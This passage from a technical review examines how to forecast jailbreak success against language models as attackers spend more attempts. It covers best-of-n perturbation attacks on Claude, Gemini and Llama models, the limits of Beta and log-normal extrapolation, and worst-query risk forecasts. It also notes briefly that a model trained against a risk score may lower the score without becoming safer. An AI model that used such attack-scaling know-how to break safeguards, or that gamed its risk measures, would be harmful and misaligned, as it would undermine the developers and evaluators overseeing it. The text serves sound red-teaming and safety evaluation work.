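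He suggests that the exponential phase reported by Halder and colleagues has the same cause, though his evidence comes from his own runs, not a reanalysis of theirs. On any fixed test set where every request can be broken, their formula must eventually hold in some form, because the lowest success rate among the requests is above zero. The dispute is about whether new requests would have even lower rates. A strong attack might keep success rates above some positive minimum across the whole population of requests, as Halder and colleagues propose, but a short list of requests would produce the same curve even without such a minimum.

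The attack on Llama 3 8B that improved faster than any power law does not settle the question either, because the cause could be a true floor or a test set too small to include the hardest cases. A judge's false alarms can also create an apparent floor. For the hardest requests, Biroli checked by hand a sample of the answers that only the lenient judge had flagged, and almost all were harmless.

The exponential phase is real for the 400 requests on the list, so a tester who cares only about those requests should include it in the forecast. Extending it to larger budgets would exaggerate how completely the attack succeeds on harmful requests in general.

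### Why accurate Beta forecasts don't settle it

Feng and colleagues' formula keeps the exponent fixed, but its accurate forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 are also compatible with a rising exponent. Suppose that 30% of requests survive 100 attempts. If the local exponent stays at 0.49, the value measured at 100 perturbations for the 7B model with the lenient judge, then 9.7% survive 1,000 attempts and 5.7% survive 3,000. If the exponent rises as it did in that test, 7.1% survive 1,000 attempts and 2.9% survive 3,000. The predicted success rates differ by less than three percentage points at both 1,000 and 3,000 attempts, but at 3,000 the fixed exponent gives about twice as many surviving requests as the rising one.

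Much of the disagreement is thus about whether to measure differences in survival in percentage points or on a log scale. Percentage points hide large relative differences once most requests have broken, while a log scale magnifies differences that may not matter in practice. On the 3B model with the lenient judge, Biroli found the Beta and log-normal models equally accurate up to about 300 perturbations. They diverged only where survival was below 0.1%, when the attack already succeeded on more than 99.9% of requests, so the difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether an attack gets through. On the 7B model, the two curves diverged within a few hundred perturbations, at higher survival, so the choice between Beta and log-normal matters more in practice.

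A rising exponent would also explain why the power-law forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues tended to predict too little success at large budgets. A constant exponent fitted to early attempts underestimates later success whenever the exponent subsequently rises. This pattern supports Biroli's view but does not establish it, because other causes are possible, including the way Hughes and colleagues reordered their records.

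His evidence is narrower than the name "general law" suggests. The long test covers two small models from one family. In most of his experiments, he perturbed the request by adding random noise to its numerical representation inside the model, which an attacker with only a chat window cannot do. A smaller test that changed the text itself supported the general form of his model but used only 100 perturbations. For the forecasts, he collected 300 answers to each of 100 perturbations, so the fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the 10,000 in the run that tested it. The result shows that the log-normal form can describe the hard tail when the data reach into it, but not that anyone could have found that tail from one answer to each of 100 perturbations.

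There is also little direct evidence that the distribution is log-normal at small p. On the HarmBench requests, a standard test of fit could not distinguish the estimates of ln p from a normal distribution, but such a test is most sensitive to the middle of a distribution. Biroli's separate estimates for individual requests leave out those with fewer than three successes, which are the requests that survival at large k depends on.

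### Data that would separate the laws

Testing more requests would be the most useful addition. If 1% of 400 requests survive, four are left, and another sample of 400 could easily leave two or six. The sampling error in the logarithm of survival is then about 0.2, as large as most of the Beta model's errors in Biroli's tests. With 10,000 requests, about 100 would survive, and the error would fall to about 0.04.

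Adding requests would also test whether the exponential phase comes from the finite size of the set. If it does, the phase should start at larger budgets as requests are added, whereas if the success rates have a real floor, it should start at about the same budget. The expected shift depends on the spread of success rates. By Biroli's fitted constants for the lenient judge, going from 400 to 4,000 requests would move the break for the 3B model only from about 110 attempts to about 155, which would be hard to see. For the 7B model, which has a wider spread, the same increase should make the break come roughly three times as late. The test therefore needs a model for which the requests vary widely in difficulty.

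To tell a log-normal distribution from a Beta one, a tester needs far more attempts per request than it takes for the Beta model's exponent to level off, and enough requests still unbroken to measure the slope. Plotted against ln k, the local exponent would reach a plateau under the Beta model and rise steadily under the log-normal one. If some requests could never be broken, the exponent would eventually fall back towards zero, because the share of unbroken requests would stop falling. Attempts should continue past the first success, so that each request yields its own success rate. People should check the verdicts on the hardest requests, where a few attempts wrongly judged successful can change the law that the data appear to follow. Larger and better-protected models would suit this test well, since their lower success rates leave more requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

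## The view that few attempts cannot determine success at large budgets

The power-law, exponential and log-normal forecasts all use n recorded attempts per request to predict success at a larger budget k. Singh and Singh object that these records generally can't determine success at k, however many requests the tester adds. They accept the mixture formula and conditional independence. Their argument applies to requests drawn at random from a population, with the same n for each.

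### One attempt per request

Suppose a tester makes one attempt on each of a million requests and 1% succeed. If every request has p = 1%, ASR@100 is 63%. If instead 1% of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do, ASR@100 is 1%. Testing another million requests once each would not distinguish these cases, because both produce an average of one success per hundred attempts. A second attempt on each request would, because almost none of the successes would repeat in the first case and all of them would in the second.

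These two populations are the extremes. Any population with an average success rate of 1% has an ASR@100 between 1% and 63%.

### Two attempts per request

A second attempt removes that ambiguity but leaves others. Consider two populations:

- In population A, half the requests have p = 0 and half have p = 20%.
- In population B, four fifths of the requests have p = 5% and one fifth have p = 30%.

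The average success rate is 10% in both populations. The chance that two attempts on a random request both succeed is 0.5 × 0.2² = 2% in A and 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 2% in B. In each population, then, both attempts succeed on 2% of requests, exactly one succeeds on 16%, and both fail on 82%, so ASR@2 is 18%. But after 100 attempts, ASR is 50% in A, where half the requests cannot be broken, and 99.5% in B.

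### Why n attempts reveal only n moments

The jth moment of the success rates is the average of p^j, which is the chance that j attempts on a random request all succeed. Populations A and B have the same first moment (0.1) and second moment (0.02), but their third moments are 0.0040 and 0.0055.

The chance of c successes in n attempts is

P(c) = C(n, c) × E[p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)].

Multiplying out the bracket gives no power of p above n, so these probabilities depend only on the first n moments. Survival at k involves every moment up to the kth. For three attempts, with m1, m2 and m3 as the first three moments,

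survival at 3 = 1 − 3 × m1 + 3 × m2 − m3.

This is 75.6% in A and 75.5% in B. The gap is tiny at first and grows with k.

Singh and Singh prove that when each request is attempted n times, for every k above n there are two populations of requests with the same probability of each possible success count but different values of ASR@k. Testing more requests makes the estimates of the first n moments of the success probability across requests more precise, but only more attempts per request give information about the higher moments.

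*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) examines how accurately the biases of many coins can be estimated from n tosses of each. Error is the average distance the estimated biases would have to move to match the true ones. For any method, there is some population for which the expected error exceeds 1/(4n), even with unlimited coins. With 100 attempts per request, that bound is 0.25 percentage points, about 25 times the success rates of around 0.01% that ASR@10,000 depends on.

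Without the missing moments, success counts cannot settle the dispute over which law survival follows. Suppose a tester makes three attempts per request, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are equally common. Success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would produce this result, and survival would follow the power law 1/(k + 1). A population with half its requests at p = 21.1% and half at 78.9% would produce the same result, but its survival would fall exponentially. At 100 attempts, survival is about 1% in the first population and less than one in ten billion in the second. Singh and Singh construct such a pair for 64 attempts per request. They also construct populations with the same counts but different power-law exponents, so even a tester who is sure that survival follows a power law could not derive its exponent from the counts alone.

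### Bounds on ASR@k

The record still rules out many values of ASR@k. When n is even, Singh and Singh calculate the exact range of ASR@k that fits a known set of count probabilities. The populations at the two ends of this range each have only n/2 + 1 different success rates. The population with the lowest ASR@k includes requests with p = 0, and the one with the highest includes requests with p = 1.

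In the two-attempt example, population A gives the lowest value. The highest comes from a population in which 1.2% of requests always succeed and the rest have p = 8.9%.

| Attempts | Population A (lowest possible) | Population B | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 44.6% | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| 30 | 49.9% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

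One attempt beyond the record, the range is less than a percentage point wide. At 100 attempts it covers half the scale.

A cruder bound needs only survival at n:

(survival at n)^(k/n) ≤ survival at k ≤ survival at n.

Survival cannot exceed the upper limit because more attempts cannot lower the success rate, and it reaches the lower limit when every request has the same p. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, ASR@1000 could therefore be anything from 70% to 99.999%. The anchored formula of Feng and colleagues, with α = 0.4, gives 88% here. That forecast is more precise than the range only because it also uses the rest of the counts and assumes a Beta distribution.

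In exceptional cases, a few attempts can determine the success rate at large budgets. Tian and colleagues give the example of coins tossed twice each, where two heads, two tails and each mixed order are equally common. The average probability of heads is then one half and the variance between coins is zero, so every coin must be fair, which determines the success rate at any k.

### The bounds on recorded data

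Singh and Singh applied their bounds to public records of Llama 3 models making 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 mathematics or programming problems. They took the recorded success shares as true rates, then worked out what one could learn from only 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such problems. The table gives survival at 1,000 attempts.

| Problems and model | From the full records | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
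|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per problem, the upper end of the range for the larger model on MATH is more than 2,600 times the lower end. With 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow, even though 1,000 attempts is almost sixteen times as many. The theorem therefore allows wide uncertainty but does not imply it in every case.

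The width of the range depends on the whole distribution of success rates, including rates that hardly matter at k = 1,000. In an artificial test, Singh and Singh kept nine hard problems fixed and varied only the success rates of 119 easy ones, all with p of at least 20%. Survival at 1,000 attempts stayed the same, but the relative width of the range at n = 16 varied by a factor of 28. Since the counts mix all the problems together, the success rates of the easy problems affect how clearly the hard ones stand out. On GSM8K, the one hard problem stood out very clearly because it had p = 0.13% and every other problem had p above 20%.

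The narrow ranges at n = 64 are also unattainable in any real test. They require the count probabilities to such extreme precision that ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was too coarse to calculate any of them, and a tester with 128 problems knows each probability only to within a few percentage points. Singh and Singh also give a 95% confidence interval, based on the cruder bound, that allows for the limited number of problems. In simulated tests of the 8B model on MATH with 16 attempts per problem, this interval typically ran from practically zero to 42% survival. A method that used all the counts would do better, but they did not build one. They also did not apply the bounds to jailbreak data, so the width of the ranges for attacks is unknown.

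### Requests that never succeed and requests that rarely do

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Half the requests have p = 10%, and the other half never succeed, so ASR@k levels off at 50%. If the harder half instead have p = 0.001%, the tester should expect 0.5 successes in the 50,000 attempts on those requests, and has a 61% chance of seeing none. ASR@1000 is still 50.5%, but ASR@100,000 is 82% and ASR@1,000,000 is nearly 100%.

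Testing many more requests would produce some rare successes, but they would not show that every request can be broken, because a few requests with slightly higher success rates could produce them while the rest stayed at zero. For example, two attempts per request produce exactly the same counts from populations A and B, even though half the requests in A never succeed and every request in B eventually does.

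Ecologists have the same difficulty when they survey a site repeatedly and never see a species, because it may be absent or merely hard to detect. *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) analyses 11 surveys of 50 stops along a bird-count route. Observers saw tree swallows at 58% of the stops. Three models of how detection varied between stops fitted the data about equally well, but their estimates of the share of stops with swallows were 67%, 78% and 92%. The highest estimate came from a Beta distribution, which allows many sites to have detection probabilities close to zero but none at exactly zero. That estimate had a standard error of 29 percentage points, so the small sample was part of the problem. For blue jays, whose detection rates hardly varied between stops, the choice of model mattered much less.

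A flat curve also does not prove that some requests never succeed. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients whose survival curves levelled off at 55% to 60%. Standard tests indicated that some patients were cured and that the follow-up was long enough to establish this. But every patient would eventually have had the event, and longer follow-up moved the plateau to about 25%. The risk in their simulation rose and fell over time, which cannot happen in a mixture of requests with fixed success rates, but a wide gap between easy and very hard requests can still produce a plateau, as in the example above.

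### The reply from those who fit models

Those who fit models reply that success rates are unlikely to follow an arbitrary distribution. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the first two moments determine α and β, and therefore ASR@k at every k. The moments shared by A and B give α = 0.8 and β = 7.2. The resulting forecast for ASR@100 is 88.6%, which is far too high for A and 11 points too low for B.

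Ecologists debated the same problem twenty years ago, when estimating how many animals a survey had missed. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, proved that the estimate is unique if the analyst assumes that capture probabilities follow a Beta distribution and surveys at least three times. In a reply printed with their paper, William Link accepted the proof but found it "not very reassuring", since analysts might not be able to tell from the data which family of distributions to assume. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, had compared a Beta distribution with one in which the log-odds of capture are normal. After five surveys, the two predict almost the same pattern of sightings, but for every 100 animals seen, the Beta distribution implies 156 unseen and the other implies 83. Jailbreak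 testers are somewhat better off because they know how many requests had no successes.

A good fit to the counts therefore supports only part of the model. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) separates testable assumptions about the observed data from the assumption that links observed to unobserved cases, which the data cannot test. Passing a goodness-of-fit test on 100 attempts per request supports the Beta distribution only as a description of those 100 attempts.

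Held-out attempts provide a stronger test. The beta-binomial model has been checked against 10,000 recorded attempts, and Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) provide newer evidence in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to reasoning benchmarks with 80 recorded attempts per problem. They used ten attempts to forecast the average of pass@1 to pass@60, with a mean error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in estimate. The combinatorial estimate was more accurate than the fitted model when k was no larger than n, and they recommend using it in that range. Their confidence intervals for larger k assume that the mixture model is correct, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty that Singh and Singh describe.

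Forecasts can also fail within the tested range. Singh and Singh fitted the beta-binomial model to 64 attempts per problem in their four cases, after a small correction for problems with no successes. Its forecasts of success at 1,000 attempts were all accurate to within five percentage points. But on GSM8K it predicted survival of 0.001%, while the corrected records gave 0.21%, because no Beta distribution can represent one isolated hard problem among many easy ones. More moments would not have fixed that error, since the assumed shape was wrong.

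Kazdan and colleagues recognise the problem of impossible requests. They simulated a set of problems in which half had p = 30% and half had p = 0. With attempts spread evenly, their model could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and it overestimated success at 1,000 attempts. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrected the forecast. They also tried a version of the model with a separate group at p = 0. Both remedies help when the budget is comparable to the number of attempts made on the hardest problems, but neither can distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.0001% at a budget of millions. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure success rates below about 0.01% from their records, and that leading developers need forecasts for budgets several orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

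Held-out tests therefore address the argument up to the largest budget recorded. If a model has repeatedly predicted success at 1,000 attempts from 100, it is reasonable to use it for the same forecast on a similar attack and target model, even though the counts alone do not guarantee that it will be accurate. For a forecast of a million attempts, the 10,000 used for checking become the new n, and the theorem applies again. A new defence can also change the hard tail, for example by blocking some requests completely, so that a previously adequate Beta distribution no longer works.

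Testers can rely less on the model without making k attempts on every request. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) points out that if some units have at least M trials, the data identify the first M moments. For attacks, making 10,000 attempts on each of 40 randomly chosen requests would give an unbiased estimate of ASR@10,000, with a standard error of up to about eight percentage points. Testing only requests that had already resisted attack would give too low a rate.

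## The view that the riskiest query should be forecast directly

The forecasts so far concern repeated attempts on each request in a test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, study a different maximum, the highest success probability among many different queries. A query is one fixed prompt, and its p is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The team wanted to use a few hundred test queries to predict the highest p among the tens of thousands a model would receive once in use. Because p is continuous, extreme-value theory can apply to its maximum.

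### Three measures of risk

Suppose users send N queries, and query i has success probability p_i. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the N probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one success if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where Π means multiplying over all N queries.

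The measures can differ widely. If each of 100,000 queries has p = 0.001%, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has p = 50% and the others never succeed, both risks are 50%, although only one query in 100,000 exceeds a threshold of 10%.

If the queries are independent random draws from a population with average success probability p̄, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p̄)^N, which is the single-request formula with N in place of k. For a given p̄, variation in success probability between queries doesn't change this risk, because every attempt draws a new query, whereas in ASR@k all attempts on a request share the same p. The same is true of a best-of-n attack on one request, where each perturbation is a new query and the request's p is the average over all perturbations.

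Worst-query risk, unlike an attack success rate, is the chance of success for someone who sends the riskiest query once. An attacker may not know which query that is, since a query with p = 2% looks the same as one with p = 0 after a single refusal.

### A line through the ten highest scores

The method first converts each test query's p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A p of 0.01% gives a score of −2.22, 0.1% gives −1.93 and 50% gives 0.37. The conversion keeps the queries in the same order, and the score has no upper limit as p approaches 1.

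Write S(ψ) for the share of all queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. To fit this line they need an estimate of S at each of the ten highest test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from the published plots that the ith highest of M scores gets the share i/(M + 1). Ordinary least squares then gives a and b.

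Let Q be the score that one query in N exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/N, so

ln(1/N) = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(ln N + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this result with the sign of b reversed. Converting back with p = e^(−e^(−Q)) gives the forecast of worst-query risk. Written in terms of p, the line is a power law:

−ln p = e^(b/a) × N^(1/a).

Because a is negative, the right side shrinks as N grows. The law of Hughes and colleagues has the same form, but its left side uses the share of requests broken instead of the success probability of a single query.

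In an example with invented numbers, a tester measures p for 999 queries. The highest p is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the top ten scores lie exactly on a line. The highest score gets the share 1/1,000 and the tenth 1/100, which gives a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For 100,000 queries, ln N is 11.51, so Q is −1.36 and the forecast p is about 2%. The last column shows the forecasts if the highest p had been 0.2% and the other nine were unchanged.

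| Queries in use | Forecast highest p | Forecast if the top test query had p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | 13% |

One query out of 999 more than doubles every forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, which comes from fitting the line to only ten points.

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. In the original example, the estimated share of queries with p above 10% is about one in 6.6 million. To estimate aggregate risk, the team simulates the N queries by drawing success probabilities at random, taking common values from the test records and rarer ones from the line.

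Extreme-value theory doesn't guarantee that the line is straight. An exponential tail, which gives a straight line, leads to a Gumbel limit, but so does a normal distribution, for which ln S keeps getting steeper. Jones and colleagues suggest that searching more queries for the highest p is a kind of optimisation similar to training, where a model's average loss (−ln of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls as a power of the computation spent. This analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but the fit has to be tested against data.

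### Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemistry and biology. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The team then used the target model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to reply to each query with one fixed sentence containing the information, so they didn't need to sample any answers. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

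The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which makes −ln p log-normal. (In Biroli's log-normal model, p itself is log-normal.)

| Worst-query risk | Line through ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in the base-10 logarithm | 1.7 | 2.4 |
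| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

These errors correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were typically off by a factor of more than 2,000. In absolute terms, the average errors were below two percentage points because the probabilities were tiny. Raising the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's mean error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely helped the baseline.

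Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would forecast too low half the time. A tester who knew Q, the level that one in N queries exceeds, and used it as the forecast would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of N queries exceeds Q is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. The fitted line tends to forecast too high, which is the safer direction. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to the shares i/(M + 1), which make the highest test scores look more common than they typically are on a log scale. For an exactly exponential tail, they calculate that the average forecast from 44 test queries for 891 queries in use matches the highest score expected among about 2.7 times as many queries in use.

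The line also did better than the baseline on the other two measures. For behaviour frequency, where the team used the probability of a single keyword, its mean log error was 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk, which the team forecast for up to 500,000 queries from 1,000 test queries, the error was 1.3, compared with 2.5.

A fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harmful help, since a model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the share that contained a keyword. Forecasts of the highest share had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 when assuming no growth beyond the highest share in the test set. The smallest share above zero was one in 500, which leaves less room for large errors on a log scale.

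Sampling also reintroduces the maximum of discrete outcomes. Suppose that all 10,000 queries had p = 1% and the tester sampled 100 answers to each. The highest observed share would almost always be 6% or more by chance alone. The tester would see a tail of risky queries, even though every query carries the same risk. Comparing forecasts with measured results would not expose this error, because sampling inflates the measured maximum in the same way.

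### Queries missing from the test set

Measuring p directly avoids the difficulty Singh and Singh describe, but a similar problem remains across queries. If a risky kind of query makes up 0.1% of use, a test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing none, while 10,000 queries in use will almost certainly contain some. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

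Schwarzer and Niekum separate this error from two others, sampling noise in the ten scores and curvature of the tail. The forecast is too high if the tail falls faster than an exponential one and too low if it falls more slowly.

They tested the method on real user prompts that moderation labels mark as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They computed each prompt's score from the probability that the model's answer begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low for at least one number of prompts in use. At the number where each model's forecasts were worst, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size. This is a harsher test than that of Jones and colleagues, because ten scores out of 44 are nearly a quarter of the data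 and hardly count as a tail.

Larger test sets did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate. In a separate analysis of a similar score on the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the maximum for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The average forecast was too low from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. They also tried five scores with 5,000 test prompts, and four gave forecasts that were too high on average. The line's tendency to forecast too high in the Claude experiments therefore cannot be relied on as a safety margin for other models or behaviours.

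Their proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a line through a few test scores predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In a game where users try to extract a password from a small model, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts left models unable to give usable replies. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because a model may lower its score without becoming safer.

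### Which population the line describes

Another extension improves how p is estimated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a judge rates an answer harmful, rather than the chance that the model produces one fixed sentence. It uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a modified model that gives harmful ones more often, then weights each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its probability estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

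Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each and used a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst-query risk among the rest. They applied the F(x)^k law for the maximum to their estimates of p, and the predictions were close. But the sample had about 2,300 queries and the rest about 5,400, and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both sets. The close match therefore supports the probability estimates more than it supports extrapolation by a factor of 100.

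For one request, Phi-4, an open model, had an estimated p of 5 × 10^(−12) in the original wording and 0.15% in the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. A forecast of the maximum therefore depends on who writes the queries. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, argue that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the spread of prompts in a dataset more than the spread of a model's answers in one situation. An example from Jones and colleagues' paper supports this argument. The worst-query risk was higher, and grew faster with N, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the queries than when Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

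The test queries must therefore come from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing them from past usage or a small beta test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related approach, which previews a new model's behaviour in realistic conversation contexts. However, Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have very different highest scores when N is large. When they drew test queries in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks, and deployment queries from the other families, the typical forecast error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

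Even past usage stops being representative when users adapt. Jones and colleagues study only people who don't change their queries in response to the model's answers. Someone who learns from refusals or copies a prompt that worked for somebody else is no longer drawing at random from the tested population. Their experiments also extrapolate only to deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would take six.

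## Are the attempts independent?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies only if every attempt on a request has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. Requests can differ in p, because the mixture formula averages over them. If either condition fails, the result can be too high or too low, depending on what the attempts have in common and whether the attacker or the provider reacts to them.

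### Attempts that share a hidden condition

Attempts may share a condition that affects them all, such as the wording of one perturbation, a conversation or the state of a server. Let p now be the success rate under one such condition, and p̄ its mean over all conditions. If the attempts are independent given the condition, the mixture formula applies to conditions as it does to requests, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k].

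A tester who knows only the overall success rate would calculate 1 − (1 − p̄)^k instead. Since (1 − p)^k is convex in p, Jensen's inequality gives

1 − E[(1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if p is the same under every condition. For k = 2 the gap equals the variance of p, because E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − p̄)² + Var(p). *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the inequality and calls the gap a correlation tax. Attempts tend to fail together when p is low and succeed together when p is high, and the attacker needs only one success.

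Suppose that for some request, 5% of perturbations give a prompt that succeeds 20% of the time, and the other 95% give prompts that never succeed. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker could spend a hundred attempts on a hundred perturbations, or generate several completions (answers to the same perturbed prompt) for each of a smaller number. With g perturbations and h completions of each, the chance of at least one success is

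1 − (E[(1 − p)^h])^g,

a formula that Biroli uses for attacks with both kinds of repetition. Ten completions of one perturbation have a 5% × (1 − 0.8^10) = 4.5% chance of containing a success, so ten such groups have a 37% chance.

| Perturbations | Completions of each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |

The expected number of successes is one in every row. In the last row, 95% of attackers get none and the other 5% get twenty on average.

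A published ASR@k can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the tester's attempts differ from the attacker's. A figure of 63% based on fresh perturbations is far too high for an attacker who keeps resending one prompt. If the tester instead recorded a hundred completions of one random perturbation, the combinatorial estimate would average 5% over many such tests, which is far too low for an attacker who changes the prompt each time.

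Differences in p between attempts don't always lower the success rate. If the attempts have different rates that are known in advance and average p̄, the chance that all of them fail is at most (1 − p̄)^k, so the formula slightly underestimates the chance of success. For example, if exactly five of a hundred perturbations are of the good kind, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%, compared with 63% when their number is random. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of variety to mathematics. It trained models to answer in several distinct ways and used a different one for each attempt. Pass@k rose by about 3% on average for two of the three models, with no loss in single-attempt accuracy.

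### The effective number of attempts

Let ρ be the correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts on two attempts that share a condition. It equals Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]. It is 0 if the condition makes no difference, and 1 if every condition leads either to nothing but successes or to nothing but failures. The success share among k such attempts has variance

[p̄(1 − p̄) / k] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Independent attempts would give the same variance if there were only

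k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

of them. Statisticians developed this effective number for surveys that question several members of each household, whose answers tend to be alike. As k grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

In the worked case, Var(p) is 0.0019 and ρ is 0.19, so a hundred completions of one perturbation count as five independent attempts. Five independent attempts at 1% have a 4.9% chance of at least one success, which is very close to the correct 5.0%, but only by coincidence. With ten perturbations and ten completions of each, the effective number of attempts is 37, which gives an estimate of 31%, while the correct figure is 37%.

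The error can be much larger. For another request, 1.3% of perturbations might succeed 39% of the time and the rest 0.5% of the time. The average success rate is again 1% and ρ is again 0.19, so the effective number is still five. But a hundred completions of one perturbation now have a 40% chance of at least one success, because every perturbation has some chance of succeeding. With a thousand completions the chance is 99%, although the effective number has barely risen.

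Bay and Yearick therefore restrict the exact result to the success share and note that pass@k depends on the whole distribution of p. Shah and colleagues apply the effective number to pass@k as a heuristic, which they call crude. For example, in public records of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, two attempts at the same competition mathematics problem have a correlation of 0.48, because some problems are much easier than others. The effective number can therefore never exceed about two. With an average success rate of 27%, the heuristic gives a pass@k of at most 48%, but 10,000 attempts solved 98% of the problems.

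The effective number is therefore a reliable guide to how precisely a tester has measured an average success rate, but for ASR@k it only indicates that the attempts may be worth less than their count suggests.

### Sending a successful prompt again

Hughes and colleagues tested how much of an attack's success comes from the perturbation and how much from random sampling of the answer. They took perturbed prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. On average, text prompts succeeded again about 30% of the time, images 25% and audio 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate audio test on Gemini 1.5 Flash with 200 repeats, the median prompt succeeded again only about 2% of the time.

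Most repeats failed, so the attack had usually not found a prompt that reliably works. But the repeats were not independent of the first success either. If one completion of a random perturbation succeeds, another completion of the same perturbation succeeds with probability

E[p²] / p̄ = p̄ + ρ(1 − p̄).

If the choice of perturbation made no difference, ρ, the correlation between completions that share a perturbation, would be 0, and a successful prompt would do no better than a fresh one. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, ASR rose from 11% at 100 attempts to 50% at 10,000. Most of the requests that succeeded therefore took more than a hundred fresh perturbations, which suggests success rates of about 1% or less per attempt. But successful prompts worked again 15% of the time, which points to a ρ of roughly 0.1.

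A perturbation that works on one request appears not to work on most others. In an audio test, Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random perturbations to all their requests, and none succeeded on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. Using the same perturbations for every request should therefore create little dependence between requests, at least for audio.

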